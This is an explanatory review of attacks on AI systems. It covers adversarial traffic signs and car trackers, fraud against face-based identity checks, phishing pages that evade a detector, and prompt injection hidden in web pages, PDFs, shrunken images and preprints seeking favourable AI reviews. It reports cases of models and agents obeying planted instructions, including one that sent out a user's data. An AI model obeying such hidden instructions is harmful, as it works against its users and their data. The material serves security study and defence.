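The Tesla test followed an attack from the sign to the car's speed, which few studies do. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) found 9,748 papers in an initial search and ended up with 21 that assessed an attack's effect on the whole vehicle.

A car's software combines detections from many camera frames before it acts. A tracker links the detections from frame to frame. It typically starts tracking an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and stops only after the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. The planning software then uses these tracks to decide whether to brake. The tracker may therefore follow a sign without interruption even if the detector misses it in half the frames.

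Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this for stop signs. They printed attacked signs at full size, filmed them from a driver's position at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four common detectors found them in each distance range. They then simulated a whole car, with a tracker, planner and controls, and made it miss the sign as often as the detectors had in the real footage. They ran the simulation ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

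The published attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the attack, but none made the car run the stop sign in any trial. The car needs about 15 m to brake from 30 mph. One of the attacks worked well on a distant sign, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues tested, the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. At that distance, the chance that the detector misses the sign in any given six frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

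They then designed attacks around the car. A sign's apparent width s grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly once it is near. At a steady speed v and η frames per second, the number of frames the camera records for each pixel of apparent width is

η · f · L / (v · s²)

where f is the camera's focal length and L the sign's real width. The camera therefore records about four times as many frames per pixel of width when the sign is near 50 pixels wide as when it is near 100. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns on all sizes equally. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by this formula and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to about 70% on average.

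The zero for the older attacks also depends on the car's settings. With gentler braking and trackers that drop undetected objects sooner, an unimproved attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs under one setting and 50% under another. Another older attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detectors, led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign. The attacker had full access to the simulated cars' detectors, so these figures show what an unusually well-informed attacker could achieve.

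### Commercial cars that store the signs they have seen

Many of the same researchers then tested real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from popular US brands. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not say which car was which. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and generated each one using two openly available detectors. They put the altered stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park and drove past them.

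Out of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, worked in all three attempts. Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred them to unfamiliar models. One of the three attacks had earlier worked on a commercial car, according to its inventors, but it fooled none of the four cars tested here.

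The test measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, not whether it braked. The researchers drove at only 5 mph for safety, which gave the cameras far longer to detect each sign than they would have in traffic, so a hiding attack might work somewhat better on a real road.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars seemed to keep signs in memory. To check, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most, but these three stored the sign and its position until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

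Storage changes the odds for an attacker. Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store what it detects, and suppose an attack works in each stretch with probability p. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed in every stretch. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding = pᵐ

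chance of faking = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of faking one is about 97%. Averaging over all frames would give 50% for both. The formulas are simplified because they treat the stretches as independent, but a pattern that fails at 20 m may well fail at 18 m too.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to reassess the published attacks. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another hiding attack fell less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. A fake sign from the same research as this second attack had a success rate of 87.6%, and 64.2% against detectors it was not designed to attack.

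Sign storage explains at most part of why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. The patterns probably also transferred poorly to the carmakers' own detectors, which would explain the failures in both kinds of car.

In 2017, Lu and colleagues expected cars to take a majority vote over many frames. Three of these cars need much less than a majority, because they store a sign after detecting it correctly for one second. So the sceptics were largely right that hiding a sign from a moving car is hard. But the same design makes a car more vulnerable to fake signs, because it stores a single false detection until it has driven past.

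The opposite design, which discards an object's movement history when the object's label changes, can also be dangerous. In 2018, with no attacker involved, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software changed its label for her at least six times in 5.6 seconds. Each time, the software discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

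### What an attacker gains and loses with each format

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the RAND Corporation, which advises the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied the choice between attacking files and attacking physical objects in an imagined conflict. They described an army that uses AI to search drone footage, radar images and intercepted speech for a valuable enemy vehicle, and asked whether the enemy could hide it. The table combines their analysis with the ballot and car results.

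| | Altered file | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker must supply the file or break into the system that carries it | The attacker must reach the object or its surroundings |
| Cost | Low for each extra copy | Rises with the distance and range of views the pattern must cover |
| Repeatability | High if the system processes every copy in the same way | Varies with print, distance, angle and light |
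| Detection | People at the scene see nothing unusual | The altered object remains for inspection |

In RAND's scenario, whether the enemy alters a drone's video or the objects it films depends mostly on access. To change the video's pixels, the enemy would first have to get into the army's computer network, and with that access it could do far more damage than fooling a classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that the enemy would have to alter objects. Someone who uploads a selfie to an identity check can alter the file without breaking into anything, and several of the fraud cases in the next section depend on that.

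Knowledge of the model mattered less than the ability to deliver the attack. The RAND team attacked a simple image classifier that was 73% accurate. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%.

The researchers computed patches against three detectors to which they had full access. In files, the patches cut detection to almost zero, but the attack was much harder to carry out through a camera. The researchers printed patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to about 120 m. Above roughly 30 m, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch for realistic surveillance distances would have to be the size of a football field, so it could hide only stationary objects.

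A patch on a moving vehicle also has to fool the detector in frame after frame. If it works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still detects the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is frequent enough for tracking software to follow it. RAND's calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. If the same viewing angle defeats the detector for several seconds, the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

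Simpler methods often worked as well or better. The researchers tried to disguise Mandarin speakers from software that identifies voices. The software recognised 82% of unaltered recordings. An attack with Carlini and Wagner's method reduced this to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and slightly lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, since Carlini and Wagner designed theirs to change what a speech recogniser transcribes, not to disguise the speaker.

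The same pattern appeared in radar images. Simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, were added to vehicles, and the detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its precision to 56%. Real reflectors would also draw attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

That example also shows how detection limits an attack's useful life. Once defenders find an altered object, they can photograph it, add it to the training data and update the model. RAND estimates that updating the software can take only hours. Finding the object takes longer, because a detector that misses a vehicle raises no alarm, so RAND recommends that people regularly check samples of the footage for such failures. Ballots have a safeguard that drone footage lacks, because officials can still count the paper by hand after the scan.

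Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide things and left decoys to later research. Their doubts about attackers' chances may not apply to decoys, because faking a sign was much easier than hiding one in the car study.

Digital attacks are harder for defenders to spot. When RAND plotted statistical features of the voice recordings, the clips with static, the quiet clips and the slowed clips formed recognisable groups, while those made with Carlini and Wagner's method were much harder to separate from the originals. But an attacker would have to deliver the Carlini and Wagner clips intact. When RAND sent clips over a radio link, static made both the altered and the unaltered ones too noisy to transcribe.

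## Attacks carried out by real offenders (2020–2026)

Researchers carried out most of the published input attacks, usually on models they had set up or devices they owned. Evidence about people who attack AI systems for gain is less detailed and comes mainly from companies, police and courts. Much of it concerns online identity checks.

### Masks and borrowed faces at ID.me

In a typical online identity check, the applicant photographs an ID document and then takes a selfie or short video. One program compares the two faces, and another, the liveness check, looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera.

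During the pandemic, several US states hired the company ID.me to run such checks on people who claimed unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, some used pictures or videos of somebody else, and some used deepfakes, which are pictures or videos that AI has generated or altered to imitate a real person.

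This figure counts only the attempts that ID.me detected, so it leaves out undetected fraud. One person may have made many of the attempts. The figure doesn't separate masks from deepfakes, so it can't be used to compare physical attacks with digital ones.

ID.me also sells protection against this kind of fraud, which is a reason to be cautious about its numbers. Vice reported that its chief executive's public estimates of national losses to unemployment fraud rose from $100 billion to $400 billion within months. He replied that one station had not quoted him directly and that his estimates had been consistent. In a document for state agencies, ID.me showed pictures of masks and said each was used by a criminal who would have succeeded without the selfie check, which assumes no other check would have stopped them.

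Outsiders can't easily test such claims. In early 2022 the company told CyberScoop that its software flagged about 8 in every 10,000 identity checks for review, but it would not say how many tries a user gets before a suspicious photo goes to a reviewer. It had not opened its face recognition technology to public audit.

### A wig and forged driving licences

Court records describe one fraud against ID.me's checks in more detail. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, Eric Jaklitsch used stolen identities from the dark web to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. The state approved dozens of them. He sought more than $7.5 million, and actual losses were at least $3.4 million. His 2023 sentence also covered a separate loan fraud.

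The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022) reported that, according to prosecutors, a New Jersey man used a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driving licences from several states. Frank on Fraud, a fraud-industry blog, adds that he wore a wig and a beard in his photos whatever the victim's age or sex.

Vassilev and colleagues, who put the scheme at $2.5 million, write that Jaklitsch used the wigs to evade the face recognition system. The other accounts suggest a simpler explanation. If the forged licences showed him in his wig, the software correctly matched them to his selfies, and the mistake was accepting the licences as genuine.

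A wig may have helped more against a one-to-many search than against a one-to-one comparison. A one-to-one comparison checks whether the selfie matches the licence, while a one-to-many search compares the selfie with those of earlier applicants to find one face used under many names. Engadget's *ID.me says it uses more powerful facial recognition than previously claimed* (2022) describes how ID.me's chief executive first denied that the company ran one-to-many searches, then acknowledged them within days. The company cited Jaklitsch as an example of the fraud these searches were meant to catch.

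The disguise was physical and perceivable, but these accounts do not show that it fooled a model. ID.me's internal investigation identified him, and Frank on Fraud reports that he had reused phone numbers, a postal address and selfies.

### In front of the camera or behind it

Identity checks have their own terms for the difference between physical and digital attacks. In a presentation attack, the offender shows a mask, a printed photograph or a screen to a real camera. In an injection attack, the offender inserts false pictures or video between the camera and the software that examines them:

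face → camera → phone or computer → network → checking software

A presentation attack happens before the first arrow ends, and an injection attack happens anywhere after the camera.

In April 2026, police in Ahmedabad, India, accused four men of using a presentation attack to take over victims' accounts in Aadhaar, the country's national identity system. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that the men used AI services to make videos of the victim's face blinking, and showed the videos on a screen during the liveness check. They then changed the phone number linked to the victim's identity, received the victim's one-time codes, and used them to open bank accounts and apply for loans.

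Police later arrested three more people. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that the group made the blinking videos from still photographs, some taken from WhatsApp and Instagram. A blink test is weak protection if software can make any photograph blink. Republic World's *Google Gemini Misused in AI Deepfake Loan Scam* reports that one of the accused worked at a service centre with access to Aadhaar systems, so the videos may not have been enough by themselves.

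AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, describes an earlier fraud in China in which two people defeated the face check of a local government's tax system by bypassing the camera. From 2018 they used a fake company to send invoices through the system and collected $77 million.

A Spanish case combined digital and physical attacks. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. He wanted to obtain digital certificates, which people in Spain use to prove their identity online and to sign documents. During live video checks, he allegedly changed his face with software, which would normally alter the video after the camera has recorded it. He also used a physical lighting rig to imitate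 the security features of genuine documents on camera.

Comiter's other axis, whether a person can notice the change, fits deepfakes poorly, because a deepfake may replace the whole face and succeeds only if the result looks genuine. Face-comparison software may even correctly match the face in the video to the victim's, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the victim was present.

### What the rules require

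In July 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its rules for services that check identities for federal agencies. The revised *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treats presentation and injection attacks separately and adds requirements for dealing with forged documents.

| Attack | Required defence | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses their own face | Face comparison | At most 1 wrong match in 10,000 |
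| Mask, photograph or screen shown to the camera | Liveness check | Fewer than 7% of impostor attempts accepted |
| Forged document shown to the camera | Live photograph and a check that the document is physically present | At most 10% of forgeries accepted |
| False video inserted behind the camera | Checks that a genuine sensor produced the video, and a search for signs of forgery | No fixed limit |

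A service might check whether a real camera produced the video by looking for a virtual camera, a program that passes off other video as a live feed. It might also look for software that imitates a phone, or a phone whose owner has removed the maker's restrictions. The service must test its forgery detector on fake and genuine media and give clients the miss rates on request.

When a staff member checks an applicant by video, the service must include unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. NIST says that liveness checks make injection harder, because the false video must also pass them, but that they cannot stop every injection attack.

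The 7% limit matters more if an offender can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again. But the calculation shows why the number of tries matters, and ID.me declined to disclose that number.

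These rules would give limited protection against a fraud like the one with the wig. A living man in front of a real camera would pass the liveness and sensor checks, and his selfie would match his own photograph on the forged licence. That leaves the document check, and a service may accept up to one forged document in ten. At that rate, about 18 of 180 forged licences would pass. A one-to-many search could expose the repeated face, but the rules make it optional, and a service must manually review the result before refusing anyone because of it.

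Results also vary between products. Biometric Update reported that a set of tests called RIVR found the effectiveness of liveness detection "highly variable", though better than that of document checks.

### Phishing pages a detector was unsure about

A phishing page imitates the website of a company such as a bank or shop so that visitors will type in their passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined how these pages get past a commercial detector. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by an attack that used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from a detector it had deployed.

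Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how one such detector works. It compares a page with the websites of well-known brands and estimates how confident it is that the page imitates one of them. There are three outcomes:

- If the confidence is high, the detector treats the page as phishing.
- If it is low, the detector treats the page as harmless.
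- If it is in between, the page goes into a queue for human analysts, and the detector does not block it in the meantime.

Suppose the company blocks pages that score above 0.8, ignores those below 0.3, and sends the rest to an analyst. A perfect copy of a login page might score 0.95. An offender who crops the logo and blurs the background might lower the score to 0.6, which is enough to keep the page online until an analyst reviews it.

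Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. In a talk about the study, Apruzzese and colleagues said the detector marked 9,000 pages as uncertain in July 2022 alone, so the two figures may count different things. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined only a small subset of the rest, so 100 in 4,600 is not an estimate of how often offenders try to evade the detector.

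The offenders behind the 100 pages had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the picture. None of the pages showed signs of optimisation. Security specialists have known about these tricks for decades, and spammers used similar ones against image filters in the 2000s.

The changes were digital and perceivable, but a visitor does not have the real page to compare with. To test whether people notice anything wrong, Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without mentioning phishing. Participants easily recognised some of the pages, but others deceived most of them, including IT experts. The results do not show how convincing an average page is, because most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made and the researchers deliberately included both good and bad ones.

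### Tyres on Russian bombers

An army that disguises its own aircraft may be attacking the input of an enemy's AI system, though it is not an offender in the legal sense. Satellite pictures from August 2023 showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings. The practice spread, and DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of aircraft at Olenya, an Arctic base.

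The War Zone, a defence news site, suggested in 2023 that tyres placed on Russian aircraft would break up their infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones, but said nobody knew how well the tactic worked. Its article *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* reported that a photograph of a Su-34 jet under tyres had appeared on a Russian Telegram channel, which gave no reason for them.

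In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of the US military command for the Middle East, said at a Washington think tank that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as US military confirmation of the tyres' purpose.

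That claim is too strong. Business Insider pointed out that Moore had not specifically mentioned the Russian aircraft. She used the tyres as an example of why soldiers need to be able to retrain models quickly, and cited no test. Her example was also a picture of a plane from above, whereas the missiles in the original theory use infrared sensors. *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* (Oleniak, 2024) also reports a view that the tyres mainly change the aircraft's heat signature. Later articles explaining the tyres often quote Moore again, which adds no independent evidence.

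Aussiedlerbote, a weak source, reports that a NATO official told CNN the tyres were probably a defence against drones, but that their effect was uncertain. None of these reports describes a missile or drone that missed because of the tyres. There is good evidence that Russia covered its bombers with tyres, and the explanation is plausible, but neither Russia's intention nor the effect is established.

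If the explanation is right, the tyres are a perceivable physical attack. Their users had no reason to hide them, because no guard oversees a missile as it approaches its target. Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the ground at Engels-2, probably as decoys. Moore worried that an army might spend six months retraining a model and then see its opponent replace the tyres with something else the next day. RAND estimates that an update can take hours, which suggests that the delay depends on how the army organises the work.

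### Demonstrations and real incidents

Collections of AI incidents often include attacks that researchers carried out themselves. Vassilev and colleagues discuss several under the heading of evasion in the real world. These include a universal way past the security company Cylance's malware detector, which researchers found, an attack on Proofpoint's email protection, and attacks on detectors of malicious network traffic, which Palo Alto Networks reported. Vassilev and colleagues state that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

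MITRE's ATLAS catalogue makes this distinction in its case labels. *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, PromptRiskDB's copy of an ATLAS entry, labels the Jaklitsch fraud an "incident". PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* uses the label "exercise" for a test in which MITRE's own staff fooled a commercial face recognition service with physical objects.

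*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how staff at iProov, which sells face verification, used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass an identity check under a false name in a test environment. The test shows that such an attack is possible with widely available tools, but not how often criminals use it.

MITRE (2023) cited the $77 million Chinese tax fraud as an "adversarial attack" on face recognition. The term is misleading here because readers who know the research might imagine a computed perturbation, whereas AVID describes a hijacked camera.

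### What offenders prefer and what investigators find

The known cases are mostly simple and visible. Hidden prompts in documents, which target language models, are the main exception.

| Case | Category | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Masks at ID.me | Perceivable, physical | The company's own checks |
| Wig and forged licences | Perceivable, physical | An internal ID.me investigation |
| Blinking video in Ahmedabad | Perceivable, physical | The victim stopped receiving bank codes |
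| Changed face in Spain | Digital, meant to look real | The software failed and showed the man's own face |
| Altered phishing pages | Perceivable, digital | The detector was unsure, so analysts looked |

Offenders may prefer simple methods because they take little effort and work well enough. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker has to get past a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam defence, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. It also does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which change affected the result.

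In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation. A criminal might well choose the faster method, since a phishing page earns nothing until it is online. On a poster about the study, Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common is more expensive than computing an adversarial example.

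But investigators may also be missing the subtler attacks. None of the cases in the table came to light because someone found a faint pattern in a picture. The phishing study would miss attacks that worked perfectly, because the researchers drew their pages from the queue of those the detector was unsure about. The detector would rate a page with such an attack harmless, so the page would never enter the queue. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove attackers don't compute gradients, and call for forensic methods that could recognise such attacks.

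Offenders' preference for cheap methods is the better explanation in identity fraud, because those methods are known to have worked and the money left a trail to investigate. The explanation is less certain for filters that screen uploaded files, since a picture that gets past one may have no victim to report it.

Companies could learn more from sample checks like those RAND recommends for drone footage. If analysts examined 3,000 randomly chosen files that a filter had let through and found no computed perturbations, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all the files it let through contained one. They would first need a reliable way to detect perturbations too faint to see.

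## Visible and hidden instructions to language models (2023–2026)

Most offenders in the known fraud cases made changes that anyone could see. In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in material that a language model reads. They often hide these instructions, because a person and a model can receive different versions of the same page.

### One stream for data and instructions

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on all the text in its context. When someone asks an assistant about a web page, the context holds three things:

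answer = f(developer's instructions + user's request + web page)

Here f is the model, and the plus signs mean that the software joins the texts end to end. This is an input attack because the attacker controls only the web page and does not change f, although Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative models separately from evasion.

An ordinary program keeps instructions and data apart, so typing a request to delete a file into a spreadsheet cell does not delete the file. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that language models lack this protection because they process their whole context as one sequence, even when developers put separators between its parts. Text from a web page can therefore imitate an instruction from the developer or the user. The survey links this to attention, the mechanism that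 sets how much each earlier word influences the next one, because injected text can draw attention away from the developer's instructions.

The risk grows when the model is part of an agent, which can also take actions such as sending emails or running commands. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit papers from 2022 and 2023 with distinguishing direct from indirect injection. In direct injection the attacker types the instructions into the system, while in indirect injection the attacker plants them in material the system will read later. The hidden texts and printed signs in this section are indirect injections.

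An injected instruction exploits the model's ability to follow instructions, which developers deliberately gave it, whereas a small perturbation like the noise on the panda picture carries no message and exploits a classifier's numerical sensitivity. The attacker can write the instruction in plain language without knowing the model's parameters, and can often reword it without losing the effect. A norm budget is a poor measure of such an attack because a single added sentence can reverse the answer.

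The two kinds of attack overlap, however. Of the 37 papers on attacks in the survey, 14 used automated search to find effective text, and six of those used gradients. The search can produce a string that looks like nonsense to a person but still steers the model, much like the noise added to the panda image.

### What a page shows and what software extracts

A web page or PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page, and a person sees only the drawn page. Software that prepares the file for a language model usually extracts the text without drawing the page. Attackers can exploit several differences between the drawn page and the extracted text.

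| Method | What a person sees | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| White or tiny text | A blank space | Ordinary text |
| Comments, metadata and other parts that a browser does not draw | Nothing | Their full text |
| Text outside the page or behind another element | Nothing | Ordinary text |
| Invisible characters, or a font whose shapes do not match the stored letters | Nothing, or different words | The stored characters |
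| An image that changes when software shrinks it | The full-size picture | A small picture with words in it |

Changes to an image usually have to be faint to go unnoticed, which limits their strength. Hidden text, by contrast, can run to several paragraphs because a person sees none of it, just as an ultrasonic command can be loud because people can't hear it. But the text is hidden only on the displayed page, and anyone who selects white text with a mouse or opens the file's source can read it.

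In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who needed an altered input that people could not distinguish from the original. Hidden text is a partial answer to this finding because a page containing it can look exactly like the original. But an attacker who writes the whole page only needs it to look normal.

Researchers use "invisible" more loosely than Comiter uses "imperceptible". Wang and colleagues report that 27 of the 37 attack papers sought invisibility. In three, the attacker hid the instructions from sight, and in another three the attacker encoded them in a format people do not normally read. In ten, the instructions were in plain language among large amounts of other material, where a person could find them but probably wouldn't look. The other 11 used optimised text that does not look like an instruction. Only the first six clearly fit Comiter's imperceptible category.

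### Hidden instructions on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino measured how often websites contain such instructions. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After excluding tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

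To find out which instructions people could see, researchers loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026 and inspected how it displayed the text.

| Where the instruction was | Number |
|---|---|
| In a part that browsers never display | 10,779 |
| In the page itself, but hidden | 2,703 |
| In the page itself and visible | 236 |
| No longer on the page | 1,583 |
| On a page that did not load | 86 |

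The first two rows make up about 88% of the total, but that figure overstates how many people set out to hide something. More than half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, the information a web server sends to a browser along with a page. A site owner who wants to address software has good reason to put a message there, whether or not people would object to it.

The text in the page itself is better evidence of concealment, and 92% of the instructions there that the researchers could still check were hidden. The most common methods were low contrast between text and background, overlapping elements, and placement outside the visible window. However, the contrast test counted text as hidden at any ratio below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, so a patient reader could probably make out some of it.

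Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to make data-collecting bots produce useless output, to forbid them to reuse personal data, or to expose them. About 1,500 injections were meant to improve the reputation of a product, source or person, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Only 13 were meant to steal information. Many sites had copied the same wording, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. The count is a lower bound because the search relied on known phrases and would have missed unusual or non-English instructions.

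Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

Models followed the instruction 3.9% of the time when software had stripped the page down to plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received the page's code. The code shows that a passage is a comment or has a font size of zero, which marks it as suspicious, while in plain text the same passage looks like any other sentence. The rate fell to 0.2% with the complete server response, but about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, often because the input was too long. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore failure to do the task.

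These figures come from a single summarisation task in which the model had no tools. An agent with access to a mailbox might behave differently, and a successful injection against it would do more harm.

### Hidden text in PDF files

PDF files pose the same problem. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that many systems extract a PDF's text before a security filter examines it. Extraction discards the file's record of where the text was, how big it was and whether a PDF viewer would have displayed it.

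A benchmark of 29,322 PDFs tests whether a filter that uses this record does better. A program generated 4,983 one-page documents such as invoices, memos and course handouts, and another program added hidden instructions to copies of them. The benchmark contains 9,774 altered files and 19,548 harmless ones, including harmless variants of the same documents. Without the harmless variants, a detector might learn only to recognise traces of the editing software.

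Given only the extracted text, PromptGuard, Meta's filter for prompt injections, caught about a quarter of the altered files in a test set of 973 altered and 1,946 harmless files. A detector that combined the text with the PDF's structure missed two altered files and wrongly flagged 78 harmless ones (4%). Models that used only structural features did much worse than the combined detector.

A 4% false alarm rate would be a burden in practice. If one uploaded PDF in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction and the rates stayed the same, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for every correct one.

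The benchmark also shows that such results can mislead. A simple classifier that counted words in the extracted text labeled every test file correctly, but it relied heavily on artificial marker words from the program that generated the files, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted its score. They also tested their own detector on types of hiding absent from its training data. For instructions concealed as acrostics, it scored the altered file higher than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. All the documents were synthetic, and the test did not include attackers who adapt to the detector.

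### Images that change when resized

Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the large one, and some of those pixels count much more than others. With the simplest method, shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel in 16 and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows the method can alter the influential pixels so that the full-size picture looks normal and the small one contains readable words.

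Earlier researchers used image scaling to change the label a model gave a picture. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used it to deliver instructions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that the attack worked on several commercial products, including Google Assistant and Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using Google's models. On some systems, a harmless-looking picture was enough to make the software send out a user's data. SecurityWeek notes that the victim sometimes never sees the shrunken picture, particularly in command-line tools.

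Evidence on how often such attacks succeed is mixed. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports that attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time when software repeatedly adjusted the image in response to the target model's answers, compared with 32.1% when the image was fixed. An attacker who cannot query the target would have to use a fixed image.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tried a different method on models whose internals they could not access. They used an image generator to build words into the coarse structure of busy scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric. Shrinking the image averages away the fine detail and leaves the words. They generated 300 images, each 512 pixels wide, and counted an attack as successful only if the model did not report the hidden instruction at full size but did report it after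 the image was shrunk.

| Width after shrinking | Average success rate on four models |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The attack therefore depends on extreme shrinking. The researchers counted it as a success if the model merely reported the words. When they put the images on web pages where an agent was working, the hidden instruction changed the agent's behaviour in only about 4% of cases. They do not claim that people could not read the words at full size, because they tested visibility with models instead of human viewers. It is unclear whether these images are imperceptible in Comiter's sense.

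### Hidden requests for good reviews

The best-known case of hidden text in ordinary documents comes from peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers for a journal or conference. Some reviewers paste papers into a language model and ask it to write the review, often against the rules.

On 1 July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The authors had used white or tiny text to ask AI reviewers for praise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. On 11 July, the journal Nature reported 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nature also reported that the idea may have started with a November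 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia research scientist suggested hiding guidance for AI reviewers.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts and sorted the prompts by content. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three gave the model a detailed outline for the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no further cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers.

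Nobody has shown that any of these requests changed a real review. Experiments give conflicting results:

- Lin cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.
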